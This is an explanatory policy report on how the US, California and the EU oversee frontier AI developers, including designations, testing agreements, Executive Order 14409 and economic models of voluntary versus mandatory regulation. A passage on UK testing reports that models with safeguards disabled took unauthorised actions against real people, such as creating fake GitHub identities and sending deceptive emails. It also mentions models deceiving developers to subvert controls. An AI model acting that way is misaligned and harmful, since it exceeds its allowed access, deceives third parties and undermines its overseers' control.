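# Voluntary and mandatory government oversight of frontier AI developers: the trade-offs of engaging early

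## What can a government ask of a frontier AI developer, and what does designation mean?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States the term usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. Official interest rose sharply in 2026, mainly because models that can write software can also find flaws in other people's software. Officials also worry that models could help with biological and chemical weapons or escape their developers' control.

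Government oversight here means any arrangement through which a state learns what a developer is doing, checks it or limits it. A developer can negotiate with officials over testing, security and official status before any law compels it to, or it can wait for binding rules. Which is wiser depends a good deal on what a government can demand and what happens to a company that declines.

Designation is an official decision to place a model or company in a category that carries special duties, restrictions or privileges. The consequences depend on the rule behind the category, so a designation may require nothing of a company or may bar it from a market.

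Laws on frontier AI commonly use the amount of computation in training to decide which models they cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A covered developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text of the rule.

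A threshold based on computing power lets a company tell before training starts whether the law will cover it. California's legislature told the state's Department of Technology to consider this whenever it recommends new definitions. But computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do, and the European Commission is reviewing its own threshold.

The US government chose to test capability instead. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on their capability in cyber operations. The benchmark is secret, which the law firm Cooley contrasts with the EU's public criteria in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, warned that secrecy may let the government widen or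 narrow its review without public notice or consultation. A capability test probably tracks danger better than a count of computing operations does, but developers cannot easily plan around a secret benchmark.

### What the requirements cover

Most of what governments want from developers concerns the security of the model's weights, testing, incident reports or control over who gets access.

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. California therefore requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. The EU requires providers to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure, under a provision that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

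The company, an outside auditor it hires, or government staff can do the testing. The specialist government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Officials usually want pre-release access, meaning a chance to test a model before its wider release.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. A developer has 15 days to report one to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose frontier model was stolen might have nothing to report if no one had yet been hurt. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer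 to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Control of access concerns who may use a model and when. A developer may give a powerful model early to "trusted partners", usually organisations that will use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Access controls can also shut people out. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the US export control directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff.

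### From request to prohibition

The weakest instrument is an informal request. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners because US officials asked it to. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a private intelligence firm, attributes this to pressure from the administration. A company can legally refuse such a request, but it risks losing the goodwill of a government that may hold other powers over it.

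A voluntary agreement puts the request in writing. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, agreed to give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that these agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Refusal carries no legal penalty either, though it can bring public pressure. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

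A company that signs a voluntary commitment and then fails to meet it may face no penalty. Under the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, each company promises internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding". *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (央视新闻, 2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, cited US media as saying that the document contains no mechanism for enforcement or punishment.

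Governments are also customers and can write conditions into their contracts. A supplier who rejects those conditions ordinarily loses only the sale, but a government may go further. According to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), Anthropic refused pressure to remove protections from its technology. The Defense Department then tried to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts the use of a supplier's products in military contracts.

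A code of practice is an intermediate step between a voluntary promise and a law. Officials draft it with industry and others, and a company may follow it to show that it meets a legal duty. The European Commission describes the EU's code for general-purpose models as giving signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not sign must prove compliance another way, such as a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The think tank interface (2025) attributed the code's weight to the enforceable act behind it, which earlier international commitments lacked.

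Under a statutory duty, refusal is unlawful and can lead to a fine. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. In the EU it is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The California maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue per violation for a company with revenue just over $500 million, and trivial for a much larger company, while the European maximum grows with turnover. California's SB 53 also makes it unlawful for a large developer to fail to follow its own published safety framework, so the company in effect writes part of the rule that the state can enforce against it.

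Under a licensing requirement, a developer cannot lawfully release a model until it has applied to an authority and received approval. Executive Order 14409 expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Collin Hogue-Spears, an executive at the software security company Black Duck, argued in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that voluntary review is as far as a president can go without Congress. That is one practitioner's reading, but the Congressional Research Service also treated federal testing requirements as a choice for Congress to consider.

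Prohibition forbids a product or a use outright. Companies that engage in practices the EU bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. The Commission can also have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *Article 93* calls this a power to "request" measures, the same word used for OpenAI's limited launch in Washington, but a provider that ignores the Commission's request can be fined. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

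### Five designations compared

The table lists five categories, some of which can apply to a frontier developer and others to its models. More than one can apply at the same time.

| Designation | Who decides | What triggers it | What follows | Is the developer heard first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered frontier model (US) | The director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | No duty under the order itself; the developer may offer the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners | The order grants no right to a hearing, but a developer may start the discussion |
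| General-purpose model with systemic risk (EU) | The provider notifies the Commission; the Commission can also designate on its own initiative | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or an equivalent impact | Duties on risk, incidents and cybersecurity; a place on a public list; fines for breach | Yes, through arguments sent with the notification; after a Commission designation, a request for reassessment from six months on |
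| Large frontier developer (California) | No official: the company applies the statutory test to itself | A model above 10²⁶ operations and group revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, transparency and incident reports; penalties of up to $1 million | There is no decision to contest; the company can defend itself if the Attorney General sues |
| Supply-chain risk (US defence) | The Defense Department | A finding that a supplier poses a security risk | Restrictions on the supplier's products in military contracts | Depends on the statute that the department uses |
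| Export-controlled item (US) | The Commerce Department | A national security concern about foreign access | Limits on supply to foreign countries or foreign nationals | Not assured: Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the June 2026 directive |

The last column matters most to a company deciding whether to talk to officials early. The EU procedure is the most complete. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. A later request for reassessment must give new reasons. In the American federal cases, a developer has much less procedure available, and informal contact beforehand may be its only real chance to make an argument. For covered frontier models, it would make that argument to the head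 of an intelligence agency rather than to a civilian regulator, a choice that Ropes & Gray (2026) singled out.

### Whether joining is voluntary, and whether staying out is free

A company may be free to decline an arrangement and still pay heavily for declining. Arguments about "voluntary" oversight often run the two together.

Signing the EU code is optional, but the AI Act's duties bind a provider whether or not it signs. A provider that doesn't sign gives up an easy way to prove compliance and faces closer questioning. These terms are public, so a company can estimate the consequences before it decides.

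Executive Order 14409 is harder to classify as voluntary or mandatory. On paper, developers need not take part and face no sanction for declining. The Center for American Progress nevertheless called the resulting framework voluntary "in name only", because the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI accepted a restricted launch two weeks after that. These events show that the government had a compulsory power and was willing to use it, but not that officials used it to punish a refusal to cooperate. Their reported concern was a way around one model's safeguards, and the Center itself acknowledged that the action may have been legitimate.

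The framework's text might settle part of the dispute, but the White House has withheld it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Developers can read the order's assurance that participation is voluntary, but they have no comparable document on what happens if they decline to participate.

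### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- July and September 2023: Fifteen companies make voluntary AI safety commitments to the Biden administration in two rounds; the White House (2023) announces the second on 12 September.
- 10 July 2025: The European Commission publishes its code of practice for general-purpose models, three weeks before the legal duties start to apply.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
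- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order that empowers the Attorney General to sue states over AI laws, as lawyers set out in Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025).
- February 2026: The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic begins.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: Anthropic announces that it has received an export control directive.
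- 1 and 2 August 2026: The White House's deadline for the voluntary framework falls on the first day; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin on the second, as scheduled in the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.
- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the Joint Commitment, as reported by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
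- December 2026: California's annual public reports on critical safety incidents are weeks away, with the first due from 1 January 2027.

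## Why would a developer negotiate before the law requires it?

Economists studied this question long before AI, mostly in environmental policy, where companies often agree to cut pollution before a legislature makes them. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, distinguish explanations in which customers, workers or investors reward a company for volunteering from those in which the company hopes to prevent or shape a law that would cost it more. The economist Thomas Lyon concluded in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003) that the chance to influence regulation explains most of what companies do voluntarily, and that cost savings and green consumers play a modest part.

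Much of the theory therefore starts from a regulatory threat, which is the prospect of binding rules if officials judge voluntary action insufficient.

### The most a company should accept

The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator wants a company to do something costly and offers it a voluntary agreement. If the company refuses, the legislature imposes a mandate with some probability, which the model takes as given.

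Suppose the mandate would cost the company C_M and would pass with probability p. Refusal then has an expected cost of p × C_M. If an agreement would cost C_V and would remove the threat altogether, the company should accept whenever

C_V ≤ p × C_M

With C_M = 100 and p = 0.4, the limit is 40. A company that turns down a deal costing 35 saves 35 today and takes on an expected cost of 40. For an AI developer, C_V would include staff time, sales lost during testing and the damage from any secrets that leak.

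If p rises to 0.7, the limit rises to 70, so a government with a more credible threat can ask for more. Segerson and Miceli (1997) found this pattern in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. They also found that with a single company, there is always a deal that benefits both sides.

Fleckinger and Glachant give two reasons why a government would settle for less than the law it wants. A deal is certain while the law might not pass, and a deal saves the regulator the work of persuading the legislature. Suppose the mandate would be worth 200 to the public, the campaign to pass it would cost 10, and it has a 40 percent chance of passing. Trying for the law is then worth 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70, and the government gains from any deal worth more than 70. The company may well accept such a deal, because the first precautions are usually the cheapest and most useful, so spending 40 percent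 of the mandate's cost can buy much more than 40 percent of its benefit. The terms the two sides reach, between the limits of what each will accept, depend on who bargains better.

### When the agreement leaves some of the threat in place

The limit of 40 holds only if the agreement removes the threat. A US president cannot promise that Congress, the states or the next president will leave a developer alone. The calculation below extends the basic model to cover this risk.

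Suppose that signing lowers the probability of a mandate from p = 0.4 to p′ = 0.2. If the voluntary spending counts toward the later mandate, the company pays C_V now and, with probability p′, the remainder later. It should accept when

C_V + p′ × (C_M − C_V) ≤ p × C_M

which rearranges to C_V ≤ (p − p′) × C_M ÷ (1 − p′). The limit is 0.2 × 100 ÷ 0.8 = 25. As a check, 25 now plus a 20 percent chance of paying another 75 comes to 40, the expected cost of refusing.

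If the voluntary spending does not count toward the mandatory cost, the company may still have to pay the full 100 later. The condition becomes C_V + p′ × C_M ≤ p × C_M, and the limit on voluntary spending is (0.4 − 0.2) × 100 = 20.

So a government that can only halve the threat can get a deal worth at most 25 to it in company effort, instead of 40. If signing doesn't change the probability, both limits fall to zero, and the company needs some other reason to sign.

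A promise that early work will count is worth only 5 in this example, but it matters much more when a law is likely. Suppose a mandate has a 90 percent chance of passing whatever the company does. Spending 20 early raises the expected total from 90 to 92 with full credit, or to 110 without it. A small reward from customers would cover the extra 2. A company considering the EU's code of practice is in roughly this position, since the AI Act already requires much of the work.

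Credit for acting early also affects whether companies support a law. Lyon's article in Regulation describes the George W. Bush administration's promise that firms that cut greenhouse gases early would get credit under any later mandate. The credits would have value only if a law followed, so the promise gave those firms a reason to support one.

Companies cannot easily bind themselves either. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that almost no voluntary agreements are legally binding, and a regulator can usually punish a breach only by starting the legislative process it had put off, which takes time. In Glachant's model, a company keeps its promise only if the cost of doing so, C_V, is no more than the cost of the later law, including the cost of lobbying against it, discounted for delay. If the law and lobbying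 would cost 100, and the company gives next period's costs half the weight of today's, it will keep a promise that costs up to 50 and break one that costs more. It may even sign with no intention of complying, just to postpone the law. Frontier developers probably discount heavily, because a lead of a few months is worth so much to them. Officials may also be slow to notice a breach, because a model's safety is far harder to measure than a factory's emissions.

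### What a company can gain by going early

Regulators of a new technology depend on the companies that make it for much of their information. A developer that explains how its models work can correct a mistaken assumption before it becomes part of a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. It also cites an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. The text may be hard to change by the time a formal comment period opens, so developers have a reason to talk to regulators sooner.

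Definitions and thresholds are often the most valuable parts of a law to influence, because they determine who has to comply. A developer just under a proposed threshold, such as California's $500 million in revenue, will give officials quite different advice about where to set it than a developer far above it, even if both are sincere.

Another benefit is predictability, because a company that knows what officials will test for can plan its training and release dates. The benchmark for covered frontier models is secret, so private conversation may be the only way to learn what it tests.

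Agencies sometimes reward participants openly. In one EPA programme described by Innes and Sam (2008), the agency said it would not give companies special scrutiny for staying out or relief for joining. In the later Performance Track programme, it offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews. A company could calculate the value of joining under either policy, but it cannot do so under the US framework for frontier models, which is unpublished.

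A developer may also negotiate early to attract customers. Delmas and Terlaak observe in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* that companies use such agreements to advertise responsible behaviour and to develop new skills before their competitors do. A bank or a hospital would probably trust testing by a government body more than the developer's own assurances. This advantage shrinks as more rivals pass the same tests.

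Finally, a company may hope that regulators will require everyone to take the step it took voluntarily. Lyon calls this a subtle way to raise rivals' costs. If one company meets a standard voluntarily, regulators learn that the standard is affordable and feel safer imposing it on the rest. DuPont, which led in substitutes for ozone-depleting refrigerants, had this effect when it offered to stop making the refrigerants. Meeting a standard voluntarily is more convincing than lobbying because the company has spent its own money to do it.

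### What it can lose

The same signal can hurt the company that sends it by creating a ratchet. Once a developer has shown that it can protect its model weights to a certain standard, officials have little reason to ask for less next time and some reason to ask for more. Suppose a company accepts an agreement that costs 30, below the limit of 40. If its success persuades legislators that the full mandate is affordable, the probability of a law may stay at 0.4 instead of falling to zero. The company's expected cost is then 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 58 if the early spending counts toward the mandate and 70 if it does not, compared with 40 if it had refused.

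Some laws make a developer's commitments hard to back out of. California's, for example, makes a large developer's own safety framework enforceable. A careful lawyer will respond by writing modest promises, which are less useful to the public.

If a company shows officials an unreleased model or its security arrangements and the talks then fail, it cannot take back what they learned. That information can leak or be stolen from government systems, and it may help officials write the mandate the company hoped to avoid. Testing before release also costs the company sales if rivals launch in the meantime.

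A company that concedes early also has less to offer later. If it has already given testers access, it cannot trade that access for a clearer definition or a promise of credit. Negotiating as a group may not restore its leverage. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) found that when several firms bargain with a regulator, the firm with the most aggressive attitude essentially determines the result. A joint accord is therefore unlikely to reflect one developer's willingness to do more than its peers.

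Other companies may also enjoy the benefit without sharing the cost. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this free-riding with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. A regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss the target. The table shows their profits, with Firm 1's first.

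| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If Firm 1 expects Firm 2 to join, it earns more by staying out ($100 against $96). If it expects Firm 2 to stay out, it earns more by joining and making the whole cut alone ($84 against $64), because that still avoids the tax. In the stable outcome, only one firm joins. The industry meets its target, but making all the cuts at one firm costs more than sharing them, so combined profits before tax are $184, compared with $192 under the tax.

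A stricter target makes the arrangement fragile. If the regulator wants emissions cut to 12 units, a firm that makes the whole cut alone earns $36, the same as it would under the tax. Neither firm then gains by acting alone, so both staying out is also a stable outcome.

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment face a version of this problem, because if their audits reassure Congress, developers that did not sign will escape legislation too. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, thought that industry associations could often deal with free-riders, since all firms would face a harsher regime if self-regulation failed. Dawson and Segerson are less sure and cite a European survey that found a good deal of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements made through trade associations.

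### The case for waiting

A developer is better off waiting when a law is unlikely, when signing a voluntary agreement would not make one much less likely, when early work will not count towards compliance, or when other companies will sign anyway. A small developer that has few secrets it can risk sharing and no influence over the text may reasonably leave the negotiating to larger rivals.

Ayres and Braithwaite discuss work by Langbein and Kerwin which found that, even when a law is already in force, companies often do better to hold off and negotiate over enforcement than to comply at once. Bargaining at least postpones the cost of complying and may reduce it.

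Ayres and Braithwaite proposed an "enforcement pyramid", in which regulators penalise delay with increasing severity. An agency begins with persuasion, which should make up most of its work, then moves up through warning letters, civil fines and criminal prosecution to suspending and finally revoking a licence. It returns to milder measures when the company cooperates. A second pyramid applies to a whole industry, with self-regulation at the bottom and detailed rules with automatic punishment at the top. In between is "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the state ratifies and enforces them.

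The intermediate steps matter because an agency whose only penalty is drastic can seldom use it. If officials can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, the station knows that they will tolerate most offences. By this reasoning, a developer has less to fear from a government that can only make requests or shut down a product than from one with options in between. But officials did use a drastic power in June 2026, when they imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, which is a reason to be cautious about this argument.

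A company that declines to negotiate can still improve its conduct on its own. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that do this just enough to keep the public from demanding a law. Organising a political campaign is costly, so if companies solve most of a problem themselves, voters may decide that the rest is not worth the trouble. The economists found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by growth in the membership of conservation groups, increased. A developer that acts alone can keep its secrets and avoid making promises to officials, but it receives no promises in return.

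### The case for asking for law at once

A developer that already takes expensive precautions may want a mandate. Suppose the law requires work costing 100 and the company already does 70 of it. The law costs it another 30, so it benefits overall if making its rivals comply is worth more than that, perhaps because they can no longer undercut its prices or release models sooner by skipping tests. Lyon's example is the aluminium company Alcoa, which had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 percent from their 1990 level. Alcoa decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation, and wanted the law to take past reductions into account.

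A law can also help companies trust one another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator sets minimum safety levels, the two companies agree how to share the revenue, and then each invests in turn. When the regulator set suitable standards for both, each could rely on the other's investment, both earned more than they would have without regulation, and the product was safer.

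The rule's effect depended heavily on which company it bound. When the regulator set a weak standard for the specialist alone, the developer could spend less on safety, knowing the specialist would have to make up the difference. The finished product could then be less safe than with no rule at all, and in many cases the developer was better off. Laufer and colleagues used assumed costs and revenues rather than data, so the size of these effects in practice is unknown. But their result is a good reason to check which companies a proposed law would bind before giving a developer much credit for supporting it.

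A company that asks for a law risks losing control of the text. George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, described in 1971 how politics dilutes the benefits an industry seeks. Small firms gain influence beyond their market share, official procedures take time, and outsiders get a say. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. A frontier developer that invites Congress to legislate might end up with exemptions for its smaller competitors and duties it never proposed.

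### When the public does worse

Whether a voluntary deal is good for the public depends on what would have happened without it. In the earlier example, the government would accept a deal worth 100 to the public because its gamble on a law was worth only 70, although the law itself would have been worth 200 if passed. Supporters of the deal can correctly compare it with the 70, and critics with the 200. They disagree about p, the chance that the legislature would have acted, which nobody can observe once the deal has gone ahead.

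Companies can also lower p, the probability of a law. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a company that improves its conduct before talks begin leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, so the regulator pushes less hard for one. With the original numbers, if the company first spends 10 on its own and the probability of a law falls from 0.4 to 0.3, refusing a deal now costs it 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. The most it will accept in total therefore falls from 40 to 37, including the 10 it has already spent. The early effort leads to a weaker agreement, even though it looks generous. Fleckinger and Glachant found that such self-regulation lowers social welfare when a voluntary agreement follows, but raises it when the regulator's only other option is a mandate.

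The order of events matters. Fleckinger and Glachant acknowledge that Lyon and John Maxwell reached the opposite result in a model where the government tries to legislate first and offers a voluntary agreement, with a subsidy, only if legislation fails. The order in Washington as of 2026 is closer to Fleckinger and Glachant's model, with published company safety policies first, negotiated arrangements next and perhaps a federal statute later.

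A voluntary programme can also be a sign that there is no threat of regulation. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, treats many such programmes as weak tools that governments use when political opposition has blocked stronger ones. President Clinton's administration, for instance, gave up on an energy tax in 1993 and offered subsidies and voluntary schemes instead. Companies that expect a voluntary programme if a bill fails have more reason to fight the bill. The public then gets a small improvement, but a large one becomes less likely.

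Companies also lobby legislatures, so legislation is not always better than a voluntary agreement. Glachant found that if a regulator could enforce voluntary agreements perfectly, they would always do better than the law a lobbied legislature would pass, because companies would accept stricter terms to save the cost of lobbying. With imperfect enforcement, agreements do better in two situations. In one, the legislature resists lobbying and the company cares about future costs, so the threat of a strict law keeps it complying. In the other, the company is impatient, but the legislature is so easily swayed that the law would be weak anyway. Segerson (2013), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection and Resource Management*, similarly concluded from the wider literature that voluntary approaches can be effective in some settings if they are carefully designed, but are unlikely to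 work without careful design.

### Capture

All of these models except Glachant's treatment of Congress assume a government that is trying to serve the public. The theory of regulatory capture drops that assumption. Capture means shaping regulation to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The theory's best-known source is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. Stigler held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Industries seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, curbs on substitute products and help in fixing prices. Limits on new competitors are especially valuable because those competitors would otherwise share in any subsidy.

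Stigler's evidence included state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where trucks threatened railways less. They were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better, so the public's interest in its highways had some influence too. Fifty years after Stigler's article appeared, a critic in ProMarket listed overclaiming as the first of its five main weaknesses.

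*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of AI that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, the information gap between industry and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Early engagement adds to the risk through the information gap, because the knowledge that makes a developer useful to officials also lets it steer them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this can happen without corruption. An official who hears mostly from three or four companies may come to see the problem as they do.

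Proving capture is difficult. Tran and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, warn that a rule matching one group's wishes does not prove capture. The group may have been right. A stronger case would show that the industry's influence led officials to give up an option that was better for the public.

Ayres and Braithwaite saw that the cooperation they recommended would bring officials and companies close together, which invites capture. Their remedy was "tripartism", which gives citizen groups a part in the regulatory process so that someone outside the relationship can object. Braithwaite later argued more strongly, in *Responsive regulation*, that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, complained that later scholars kept the pyramid but neglected the questions about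 the public good that surrounded it. Tripartism would currently be hard to apply to covered frontier models because the threshold and the framework are both secret.

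## How does voluntary designation and pre-release access work in the United States?

American officials tested AI models under agreements with developers for almost two years before Executive Order 14409 created a formal category for the most dangerous ones. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, and in August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

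Testing continued after the change of name. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated both agreements to suit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

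The newer agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may also hand over versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers want those versions because when a model refuses a dangerous request, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. These versions are also among the most sensitive things a developer can share, because they may comply with such requests.

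CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations, mainly of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although most documents from mid-2026 use the old name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers that signed up for technical testing by a standards agency may reasonably wonder who else will receive the results.

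UK AISI also tests models on a voluntary basis, and its work in July 2026 shows two risks of taking part. A government test can itself cause problems, and the tester may then publish an account of them that names the developer. The institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access during cybersecurity evaluations and turned off key safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute said they stemmed from a few connected behaviours. The American order, by contrast, keeps its benchmark process secret.

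### Section 3 of the order, step by step

The third section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had 60 days and had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent body. The section does not mention CAISI itself.

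The agencies first build the classified benchmark, then use it to determine a threshold for covered frontier models. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may be told its model's score but has no right to it.

The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read literally, the sentence assigning this role is about where to set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as also covering decisions on individual models, and objects that one official would then both write and apply the standard, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

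The order lets a developer ask the government whether a model qualifies, including a model "under development", so the developer does not have to wait until training ends. The order sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal.

If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and the first to get access.

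The developer and the government then "collaborate" to select the remaining partners. The order does not specify who prevails if they disagree. Its stated purposes for early access are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the government has published no criteria for partners, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, so a hospital or bank cannot tell whether it is eligible.

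Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Limits on use matter because an agency that holds a powerful hacking model for testing could also use it in its own operations. The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems would attract attackers. It also expected participants to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and results from red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

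The last clause states that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore cannot base such a requirement on section 3, but section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that believed its review had become compulsory would need another legal ground to sue.

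The order also doesn't specify what happens if officials object to what they find during their examination of a model, which can last up to 30 days. A licensing law would have to specify this, but the order leaves officials and the developer to work it out.

### What the 30 days measure

Many accounts described the order as imposing a 30-day wait before public release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* placed government access to developers' models "30 days before they plan to release the models to the public". *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) said the order gives AI labs "up to 30 days" to submit models before public release.

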